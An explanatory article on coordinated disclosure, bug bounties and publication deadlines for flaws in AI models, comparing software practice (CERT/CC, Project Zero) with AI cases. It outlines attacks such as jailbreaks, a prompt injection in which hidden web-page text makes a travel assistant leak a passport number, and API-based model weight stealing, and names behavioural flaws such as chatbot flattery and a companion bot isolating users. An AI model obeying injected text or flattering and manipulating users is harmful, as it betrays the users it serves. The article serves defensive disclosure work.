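# Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties for flaws in AI models

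## How software flaws are disclosed, and what differs for AI models

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it later, on an agreed or announced schedule. The software security field has used it for some thirty years, and many software companies add a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted both practices. Outside researchers use them to report, for example, chatbots that leak private data or help with requests they should refuse. Both practices were developed for software and assume that a product has an identifiable maker and a version number, and that someone knows how to repair the defect. For AI models, one or more of these assumptions often doesn't hold.

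### From discovery to advisory

Much of the vocabulary for disclosing software flaws comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The university describes CERT/CC as the world's first computer security incident response team. According to its *CVD Guide*, CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

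CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists five main roles. A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, which is whoever created or maintains the product. Deployers run the product and must install any fix. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, helps when a case involves many vendors, when a reporter lacks experience, or when the reporter and vendor are in dispute. One organisation can hold several roles. A cloud provider, for example, is usually both vendor and deployer.

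A researcher might discover that a web server returns scraps of other people's data when it receives a malformed request. The researcher privately sends the vendor instructions for reproducing the leak, and the vendor confirms that someone has read them. The vendor's staff then triage the report by reproducing the leak, checking whether they already knew of it, prioritizing it against other reports and passing it to the right engineers. The engineers write a patch, and the researcher confirms that it works. Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and what deployers should install. The researcher and any coordinator may also publish advisories. Users stay at risk until deployers apply the patch.

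Disclosure starts privately because describing a flaw publicly before a fix exists gives attackers an advantage until the fix is available. Secrecy is also risky, because someone else could find the same flaw, and leaks become more likely as more parties learn of it and as the wait grows. Finders therefore usually set a notice period before publishing, often 90 days for software.

A flaw can be addressed without a patch. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit. Its example of a mitigation is a Windows file-sharing protocol that administrators should expose only to a trusted local network and never to the internet, so that fewer attackers can reach it. The distinction matters for AI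 models because mitigations are common and fixes are scarce.

### Identifiers, severity scores and bounties

Organisations discussing the same flaw need a common name for it. They usually use a CVE number, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE leads. CVE-2019-8760, for instance, identifies a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. By Spring and colleagues' count, the catalogue grew from about 1,500 entries at its start in 1999 to about 140,000 by August 2020, when some 120 organisations could assign numbers.

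Agencies and security scanners can easily miss a software flaw that has no CVE number. The US government's National Vulnerability Database requires a number for every entry, and when federal security rules tell an agency to patch all known vulnerabilities, people generally read "known" as "in the database". Commercial scanners detect which version of a program a machine is running and look up the CVE numbers attached to it. A related catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of mistake. For example, "buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, while a buffer overflow in a particular version of a browser gets a CVE number.

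The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which Spring and colleagues used, an analyst answers four questions about how easy the attack is: how far away the attacker can be, how complicated the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a user has to do something such as click a link. Four more questions cover the damage: whether the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component, and how severe the loss is of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (someone alters data or behaviour) and availability (the system stops working). The base score is meant to reflect a reasonable worst case. Many organisations use it to rank what to patch first, although it measures only technical severity and its designers say that nobody should use it alone for that.

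A bug bounty adds payment to this process. The company publishes a scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts, and pays for valid reports that fall within it. Many companies run a disclosure policy without paying for reports. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* repeats the guide's observation that starting a bounty is a sign of maturity in a vendor. It makes sense for the bounty to come later, since a company that cannot handle the reports it gets for free has little to gain by paying for more.

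### Flaw, vulnerability, incident and hazard

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared reporting system for AI, extends this definition to cover safety and other undesirable effects, and calls the wider category a flaw. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. To keep the terms distinct, "vulnerability" below means a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The examples in the table concern an invented chatbot on a pharmacy's website.

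| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that let the system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The chatbot overstates the safe dose of a painkiller when customers write in Portuguese |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | Instructions hidden in an uploaded document make the chatbot reveal another customer's prescriptions |
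| Incident | A real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A customer takes the overstated dose and ends up in hospital |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | The chatbot can change orders without a pharmacist's approval |

The Portuguese example involves no attack, so a security team using the older definition could fairly reply that the report belongs to another department. The word "flaw" is meant to cover such cases. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the word a little differently, to mean unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Their definition depends on the developer having written down the intent and scope, so they want developers to publish much fuller documentation of both.

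### Where the steps fail for a model

Flaws in AI models can be harder to reproduce at triage than ordinary software flaws. A leaky web server will normally leak again if the same version receives the same malformed request. A chatbot typically picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and forbidden instructions on the next. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should prevent. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a triager who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The triager would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, while an attacker could easily automate that many with a script.

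A single bad output may also mean very little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one miss is nearly useless to the vendor. Even thousands of misses might lead only to an update of the training data, but a repeatable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. At the other extreme, some outputs are so bad that one occurrence is enough to justify a report. Whoever triages the reports has to judge case by case where each one falls between these extremes, and software triage has no standard procedure for doing this.

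Even a reproducible behaviour counts as a flaw only if it violates some expectation of how the system should behave. Nobody needs a written rule to know that a web server should not disclose other people's data, but the policies that govern a model's behaviour are often vague, private or disputed. Cattell and colleagues point to Facebook's systems for removing hate speech and harassment, which combine several models, human reviewers and an intricate rulebook. An outsider who sees a wrong decision can hardly tell whether the system is broken or has made an understandable mistake. The vendor can reject a sound report by saying that the system is operating within its normal error rate, and the outsider cannot check that claim.

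Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy, so that anyone who can push the error rate above that level has found a vulnerability. They add that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) placed 44% of vendors in a group whose disclosure policies did not mention AI, though many of these vendors build applications on generative AI.

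An advisory for ordinary software can specify the affected versions, such as "3.2.9 and earlier". This is harder for most consumer AI models because they run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can change them at any time, often without users being able to tell. A researcher may report a flaw, hear a month later that staff could not reproduce it, and never learn whether it was repaired, whether an unrelated update hid it, or whether it appears in only some of the model's responses and staff happened not to see it. The model's name also does not fully identify what the researcher tested. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people use it through a website, a programming interface (API) or other companies' products. Developers told them that they need these details to repair a flaw, yet most reporting forms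 ask only for the model's name. Other software that runs on the vendor's servers has a milder form of the same problem, and Cattell and colleagues observe that CVE numbers for such services exist but are rare.

It can also be unclear whom to tell about a flaw in an AI model. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who moved from testing software to attacking machine-learning models, raised this problem at a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A flaw in a model's API affects the developer and every company that has built something on that API, so the finder has to decide whether to notify all of them. Carlini had rules for this when he worked on software, but in AI he had been writing a paper and posting it online.

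Some flaws spread further because the same attack works on models from competing developers. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder must notify each developer separately. Software security has a similar problem with shared libraries and protocols, and CERT/CC has long handled cases with many vendors. Engineers can look for traces of a shared library, but two language models can fail in the same way without sharing any code. As Spring and colleagues point out, there is also no public list of which products use which algorithm.

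Once a developer has released a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot recall them. Old copies of ordinary software also remain in use for years, but the vendor can release a patched version, and a scanner can find the machines that still lack it. Spring and colleagues doubt that simple scans will ever detect a vulnerable model. They traced two systems that recognise objects in images. One had been available for download since 2016. The other had been rewritten in a second programming language and then reimplemented several times by other people, and they judged that tracking all the descendants would be difficult. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* adds that companies often build such models into their products without being able to inspect them. A developer can put filters around the copy it hosts, but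 those filters don't protect copies on other people's computers.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody may know how to fix the flaw. CERT/CC faced this problem in 2020, when it published a vulnerability note on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. In gradient descent, a program adjusts the model's weights little by little to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker can craft inputs that make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. The note had no CVE number, and Spring and colleagues examined what would happen if it were given one.

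The paper concluded that the flaw in gradient descent qualified for a CVE number under the letter of the rules. Several of the CERT/CC analysts consulted disagreed and wanted to file it as a type of weakness. No one owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for repairing it, and there was no known way to train with it securely. The best available advice was to surround the model with other defences. Many organisations require themselves to deal promptly with anything that has a CVE number, and this one would have stayed open indefinitely. The paper left the disagreement unresolved. In its later page on common challenges, CERT/CC still describes it as unclear what "fixing" a vulnerability means in AI.

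The flaw was also hard to score. Gradient descent is used in everything from photo albums to self-driving cars, which makes a "reasonable worst case" very hard to bound. Spring and colleagues used a car as their example. An attacker can automate the attack and carry it out remotely, without access rights or help from the user. The effects spread from the model to the vehicle, and the losses of integrity and availability are both high, since the car may crash. The published formula converts these answers into about 3.9 points for ease of attack and 5.8 for damage. It multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the effects spread, which makes 10.4, and caps the result at the maximum score of 10.0, even though a huge number of harmless products share the weakness. Spring and colleagues suspected that the problem lay more in the scoring system than in the flaw, and proposed a method that considers who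 is using the product and for what.

### Whether models need a separate process

Some security specialists think these differences are exaggerated. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) opposes separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI because attackers take the easiest way in, whether through an AI flaw or a software flaw. Components that are each safe can also be unsafe in combination, and a team that looks only at the model will miss this. At the 2024 workshop, Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon, said that about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure programming practices. Jonathan Spring, who was lead author on the 2020 thought experiment and by then an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted AI vulnerabilities to go through the existing system.

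Practice is moving toward their position. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC will now accept AI flaw reports through the new FLARE-AI system, have specialists review them and, where warranted, issue CVE numbers and alert every affected vendor. This gives people who find flaws a good place to report them. It also suits prompt injection, in which third-party text, such as an e-mail, makes a model act against its user, because the damage usually depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do.

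But the case for a single process rests on the threat from attackers, so it is weaker for flaws that can cause harm without one. McIlvenny's estimate also accounts for only half of the vulnerabilities. At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, argued that harms from AI systems are hard to mitigate because both the harm and the mechanism behind it are hard to identify. This difficulty matters more for some flaws than for others, as two cases show.

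The security company Proofpoint's e-mail filter used a machine-learning model to score messages, and outsiders could see the scores. By collecting enough messages and their scores, they could train a copy of the model and study it for ways past the original. The flaw was given the identifier CVE-2019-20634. Cattell and colleagues call it the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, although Apple's Face ID entry could reasonably be considered the first. Limiting what the interface reveals mitigates this kind of leak but does not eliminate it, since a patient attacker could still learn something from which messages get through. An engineer can make this change in one place, and a finder can check it by looking for the scores.

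A chatbot might flatter its users by praising weak business plans and agreeing with people who are wrong. Any one transcript looks harmless, so a finder has to show a pattern over hundreds of conversations. A triager then has to decide how much praise is too much, which no specification defines. The flaw involves no attacker, and unless the analyst counts bad advice as a loss of integrity, it does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The formula that gave gradient descent a 10.0 would then score it zero. The engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain the model to praise less, but it may become needlessly harsh or still flatter users on subjects they did not test. They can restore last month's version, but that version may also flatter users. An advisory could warn users to discount the chatbot's compliments, but it could not offer them a patch.

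## When to notify the developer and when to publish

In software, the notice period is usually a fixed number of days. The finder announces it in the first message, and it runs whether or not the vendor replies. Its length is a guess at how long a competent vendor needs to write and release a patch. When no patch is coming, as with the flattering chatbot, it is hard to say what the length should be based on. People who test AI models have followed the software rule only in some cases.

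### Where the fixed deadlines came from

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on a security mailing list that it would publish each reported vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that it would still withhold exploits, meaning code that shows how to use a flaw. The 45-day deadline still applies, but under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and sees no benefit in a shorter deadline. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because finders who see no prospect of publication often go public themselves to pressure the vendor to act.

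The 90-day deadline comes mostly from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. Its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). So the team set a deadline and enforced it. In 2015, after a controversy over its publishing Apple and Microsoft flaws when the companies missed the deadline, it added a 14-day grace period (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). From January 2020, it tried waiting the full 90 days even when a patch came early, Security Magazine reported. In April 2021, it began giving users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details (Paganini, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability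 disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*, 2021).

The table works through the current rule, from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Day 0 is the day the vendor receives the report.

| What the vendor does | When the details come out |
|---|---|
| Ships a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Ships a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Commits to a patch within the grace period and ships it on day 100 | Day 120 |
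| Has no patch by day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Ships a patch on day 5 for a flaw that attackers are already using | Day 35 |
| Has no patch by day 7 for such a flaw, and gets no grace period (3 days at most) | Day 7 |

A vendor that meets the deadline therefore gives its users an extra month before the flaw's details become public. If the vendor replies that it won't fix the flaw, the team publishes immediately, reasoning that the vendor has just said it isn't a security problem. Since 2020, the team has not set a new deadline when a fix proves incomplete. It adds the new details to the existing report, which may already be public. Both rules would often apply to flaws in AI models, because developers can easily dispute a report and a fix may stop only some versions of an attack.

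Other organisations have adopted the 90-day deadline. Trail of Bits, a security company, follows 90+30 in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and credits Project Zero for it. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, sets a 90-day maximum in its template *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and expects maintainers to respond within 21 days.

### The evidence that deadlines speed up patches

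The main academic study of how publicity affects patching is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It compared how quickly vendors patched publicly known flaws with how quickly they patched flaws that only the vendor knew about, using 2001 to 2003 data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. In the conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched faster when flaws were severe or the project was open source, and more slowly when CERT/CC was not handling the case.

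In the raw data, however, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones, as plotted in the blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). The post suggests that finders tend to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors deal with those first. If so, the 29-day figure depends heavily on how well the statistics separate the effect of publicity from that of severity.

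The post then fits its own model to 2,242 records and concludes that private reports took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised version. The printed output does not seem to support this. The model estimates the rate at which unpatched flaws get patched, so a positive coefficient means faster patching. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, consistent with Arora and colleagues' findings, but so is the average effect of private reporting. Unless the post mislabels that variable, its model implies that vendors patch private reports sooner. The post describes the model's quality as very poor, so it is weak evidence either way.

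Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works mostly as a threat of publication. The best figures on that threat are Project Zero's own. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 vulnerabilities. Vendors patched 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days. They patched 238 of the remaining 298 (80%) during the 14-day grace period, which suggests that engineers were working to the deadline. The team published the other 60 unpatched. It also observed a 40% faster response from one vendor over seven years, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

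These are Google's figures about its own policy, with no comparison group, and some vendors might have improved over the decade anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from making other reports wait. Still, the same researchers had tried the alternative for ten years and got worse results, which is a decent reason to set a deadline. But all of this evidence concerns software that the vendor knew how to repair. Where repair was hard, even Project Zero sometimes extended its deadline. It did so in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days.

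### How researchers carried the 90 days over to models

AI researchers borrowed the language of disclosure from software security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts. Aaron Gokaslan, who was interviewed for that paper, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. The comparison was loose, because a delay in software gives the developer time to release a patch, and no one was about to release one for fake news.

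The borrowed rule has since become standard advice. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which covers research on attacking language-processing systems, recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For models with public weights, it recommends only a best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the files.

The rule worked well for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which recovered part of the weights of commercial models using only ordinary API access. A language model scores every word it might produce next by multiplying a shorter list of internal numbers by a large matrix, and the researchers worked backwards from the scores to the matrix. For under $20, they extracted the whole matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and learned that the shorter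 lists held 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the list and estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

Before publishing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable. They followed the standard 90-day period, according to the project's web page. Google changed its service first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper went online eight days later, on 11 March. If the full 90 days had passed by then, the companies had heard about the attack by about 12 December 2023. According to the paper, the changes either block the attack or make it more expensive, so at least some of the repair was a mitigation.

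The disclosure practice used for software suited this flaw because the attack depended on API features that exposed the scores or let customers adjust them. Google and OpenAI could therefore respond without retraining their models. Some of the same researchers had also notified OpenAI in 2023, after extracting training data from ChatGPT.

A single publication date works less well when more developers have to be notified. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect traces such as the size and timing of encrypted traffic. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired by the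 end of September, before Microsoft had finished. The extra weeks therefore protected Microsoft's customers, but they didn't help customers of the providers that had refused or never replied, who might have wanted to know about the flaw sooner.

Researchers sometimes set the disclosure date by the academic calendar. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) describes an attack on models that read images. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, offered them a mitigation, and proposed to coordinate disclosure with the release of a conference's proceedings, which gave the companies about 90 days. The researchers were willing to adjust the date, but neither company had replied by the time they revised the paper. A preprint was already public by then, so the 90 days could protect only what it left out.

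Other researchers publish without notifying the developer. *ADVERSA* (2026) reported jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without first warning any of the three companies, on the grounds that the general methods were already in the literature. That is a fair reason for not waiting 90 days to publish, but a weaker one for not notifying the developers at all, since they may know about a general method without knowing that it still works on their current models.

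### Transluce's rule for flaws without a patch

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, attempts to set a rule for AI flaws that patches may not fix. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, designed the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard setting minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The requirement is that evaluators publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's summary of the requirement does not specify a notice period. If that summary is complete, an evaluator could comply by giving two weeks' or six months' notice, and Transluce chose the 60-day period itself.

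The 60 days apply to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities, which are reproducible flaws that meet three conditions: people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, malicious actors could use it to do concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The category includes ordinary security holes and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as those tied to offensive cyber or biological capabilities. It also includes universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden requests.

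That definition includes universal jailbreaks by name, but they may not meet its third condition because developers may have no specific fix for them. Transluce would presumably still notify the developer, since publishing first could cause severe harm.

Transluce will generally tell the developer first and go public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It does not promise the developer the full 60 days. If Transluce thinks a flaw transfers to other companies' systems, it may tell those companies too.

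Most problems with a model's conduct fall into a second category, behavioural flaws, which covers sycophancy, manipulation, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health, among others. Here Transluce promises no notice and decides case by case, using three tests:

1. Does a reasonable, specific and feasible fix exist, or is the problem an unsolved scientific one?
2. Is the developer likely to fix the flaw within a reasonable notice period?
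3. Does keeping the flaw private in the meantime help public safety or harm it?

The third test departs furthest from software practice, where people mostly assume that early publication helps attackers. Publishing the finding that a chatbot manipulates its users doesn't help attackers, but it does help a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager. The second test is harder to apply, because the finder has to predict what a company will do. This is easy if the company ignored the last three reports, but for a first report the finder is mostly guessing.

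The policy also has five exceptions:

- **Information hazards.** Transluce may withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as help with producing chemical or biological weapons. This applies especially to models with public weights.
- **Evaluation integrity.** It may keep back some attack strings even from the developer, so that it can later check whether the repair covers more than the examples in the report.
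- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no notice to companies that offer no safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith testers) or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** Non-disclosure terms that come with privileged access may override the policy, much as confidentiality terms can in a bounty.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

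The exception for uncooperative developers gives them a reason to treat researchers better, but withholding notice leaves their users exposed in the meantime, and those users had no say in how researchers were treated. The exception makes most sense for behavioural flaws, where early publication can help users.

### Waiting, publishing at once and withholding

Waiting to publish is worthwhile when the developer can use the time to protect people, as Google and OpenAI did in the model-stealing case. An open-ended wait is much harder to defend, given Project Zero's experience when vendors set the dates. Attackers may also find the flaw during the wait. Project Zero says this happens often enough to affect its policy, though it cannot say how often. The problem is probably worse with jailbreaks, since anyone with an account can look for them without source code.

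The split-image attack researchers concluded that they should publish because the flaw was already present in deployed systems and silence would only delay work on defences. Project Zero makes a more developed version of this argument, maintaining that publishing an unpatched flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Each of its reports usually covers a single link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have found another link. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, so users are not exposed for long.

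This reasoning applies poorly to jailbreaks. A working jailbreak prompt is often the entire attack, and anyone who can copy and paste can use it. Project Zero itself observes that attackers who reuse published bugs prefer those that need little further work. If the developer has to retrain the model, a fix may not come soon. Immediate publication is much easier to defend for a behavioural flaw that attackers can't use, or for a finding that is already public.

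Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Many withhold some material permanently. The prompts that worked in *ADVERSA* are available only on request, and the split-image researchers say they will withhold their attack code however the companies respond. But *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* argues that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are short of time and need working examples. It therefore favours releasing code where appropriate, and suggests that researchers who consider their code too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish at all. Project Zero releases demonstration code for similar reasons, and adds that attackers can work out the flaw from a patch anyway, so withholding the details mostly disadvantages defenders.

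That last argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Attackers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but they cannot download a hosted model's weights before and after a repair. They can probe the model from outside, but that is slower. Withholding a method may therefore delay attackers longer for hosted models than for software.

If a researcher withholds the method, nobody else can check the finding. In July 2026 the pseudonymous researcher Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and said he was withholding it. Someone with a much weaker finding could make the same announcement, because without the method outsiders cannot tell which models it works on, how reliably it works, or whether a developer has since blocked it.

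*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) offers a way around this by dividing its material into two sets. The public set contains the test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. The restricted set contains the full transcripts and shows which provider's model produced each one. Affected providers get the restricted set so they can fix the flaws, and peer reviewers get it in confidence so they can check that the results are real. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, but that is better than relying only on the finder's word.

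Finders of flaws that affect several developers must also decide how many people to tell before publication. CERT/CC shares information widely, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. For a transferable jailbreak, the CERT/CC approach seems better despite the risk of leaks, because a developer who isn't told in advance learns of the attack on the same day as everyone who wants to use it.

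### Whether AI-assisted bug finding is shortening deadlines

AI systems that search for software flaws make it more likely that an attacker will find a flaw before its notice period ends. In an article abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway argues that frontier models can now find exploitable vulnerabilities on their own at unprecedented speed and scale. She calls for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair, before adversaries take advantage.

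If she is right, waiting 90 days to publish is more dangerous than it used to be, which favors a shorter notice period. But the same tools can send a vendor far more reports, and a vendor with a longer queue needs more time for each one. Unless automated repair keeps up with automated discovery, that favors a longer period.

The best-known disclosure deadlines have not become shorter. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it says publicly, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has found one (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor, the product and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The trial left the 90+30 schedule unchanged. Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder, joined on the same terms, so the flaws it discovers also get the full 90 days. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline it set in 2000. Transluce allows 60 days, but its policy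 does not link that figure to AI-assisted discovery.

Early notice of this kind might suit AI models well. Project Zero hopes it will help companies that build on other vendors' software prepare for a patch, and companies that build products on a developer's model are in much the same position. They would learn that a fix was coming, and when, but not how to carry out the attack.

### Choosing a date for three hypothetical flaws

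Before sending anything, a finder should read the terms of the reporting channel. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, 9 allow public disclosure, and it is better to discover that a channel is one of the other three before agreeing to its terms. After that, the practices of Project Zero, CERT/CC and Transluce suggest a rough order of questions:

1. **Is someone already using the flaw to hurt people?** If so, tell the developer the same day and plan to publish a warning within about a week.
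2. **Is the method already public?** If so, a long wait protects almost nobody. Send the developer a report anyway and publish when ready.
3. **Could the developer make users safer within 60 to 90 days?** A filter, a change to the interface or a return to an earlier version would count. If so, put a date in the first message and keep to it unless the developer shows real progress and asks for more time.
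4. **If not, who benefits from silence?** If users could protect themselves by knowing, publish soon. If attackers would gain more than users, publish only that the flaw exists.
5. **What could a stranger do with the details?** Settle this separately from the date, because some details should stay private after publication.

Suppose a travel-booking assistant reads a hotel's web page, and hidden text on the page (a prompt injection) makes it send the customer's passport number to the hotel. The finder sees no sign that anyone is exploiting the flaw and no earlier report of it. The developer can stop the leak by making the assistant ask permission before it sends any document, so the kind of deadline used for software flaws makes sense. The finder reports the flaw on 2 March and sets a 90-day deadline of 31 May. The developer ships the change on 20 April. Under the 90+30 rule, the finder publishes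 the details on 20 May, giving other companies that use the assistant a month to update. If the developer had replied in March that the assistant was working as intended, the finder could have followed Project Zero and published then, though leaving out the exact wording of the hidden text would be kinder to customers.

A universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from three developers' models is a harder case, especially if one developer has released its model's weights. The finder should notify all three on the same day. Two of them can add filters and monitoring to the models they host. The developer that released its weights cannot recall downloaded copies, but it can alert hosting platforms and train its next model differently. After 60 or 90 days, the finder publishes that the jailbreak exists, which models it affected and which developers have acted. Only the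 developers and a few trusted reviewers receive the full method. The exact publication date matters less than it did for the travel assistant, because the full method is never made public.

Finally, suppose that a companion chatbot, over weeks of conversation, talks lonely users out of seeing their friends. The finder has hundreds of transcripts of this. Nobody knows a specific fix, and the developer is unlikely to find one in 60 days. The finding is useful to users and their families but not to attackers, so Transluce's tests all favour early publication. A week or two of notice is still sensible, since the developer may point out that it has already withdrawn the version the finder tested. If the developer replies that it can restore an earlier, less clingy version within ten days, the finder loses little by waiting and testing that version before publishing.

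## Writing a flaw report and sending it to the right recipients

After settling on a publication date, the finder has to write a report that the developer's staff can act on. A screenshot of one bad answer is rarely enough, because a model's flaws can be hard to reproduce. The finder also has to work out who should receive the report, which is hard when several companies' models share the flaw. Researchers have proposed standard contents for flaw reports, and some of them have built FLARE-AI, a system that prepares one report for many recipients.

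### Judging a flaw against the developer's own documentation

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which builds on the model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Developers would extend the card to cover the whole system, including any filters around the model. The card would state the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, which would mainly serve to exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't solve within a year. A finder would submit one or more inputs with the outputs that the model should not have given, and argue that those outputs violate the card.

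The developer's staff first check whether the inputs and outputs support the claim, then whether the flaw is within the scope and contradicts the intent. They can also ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. A finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which Cattell and colleagues consider the main part of the proposal. They point out that in ordinary software disclosure, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can only go public and campaign for recognition.

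One of their sample targets shows why a panel might be needed. It requires a malware detector to miss no more than 10% of malicious files, measured on the accumulated data of each customer with over 100 devices. Suppose a finder gives the detector 1,000 malicious files and it misses 180. That looks like a violation, but the developer can reply that the finder chose unusual files and that the detector meets its target on customers' data. Only the developer has that data, but the panel could ask to see it, decide with the developer whether it is too sensitive to show the finder, and rule on the dispute without a public fight.

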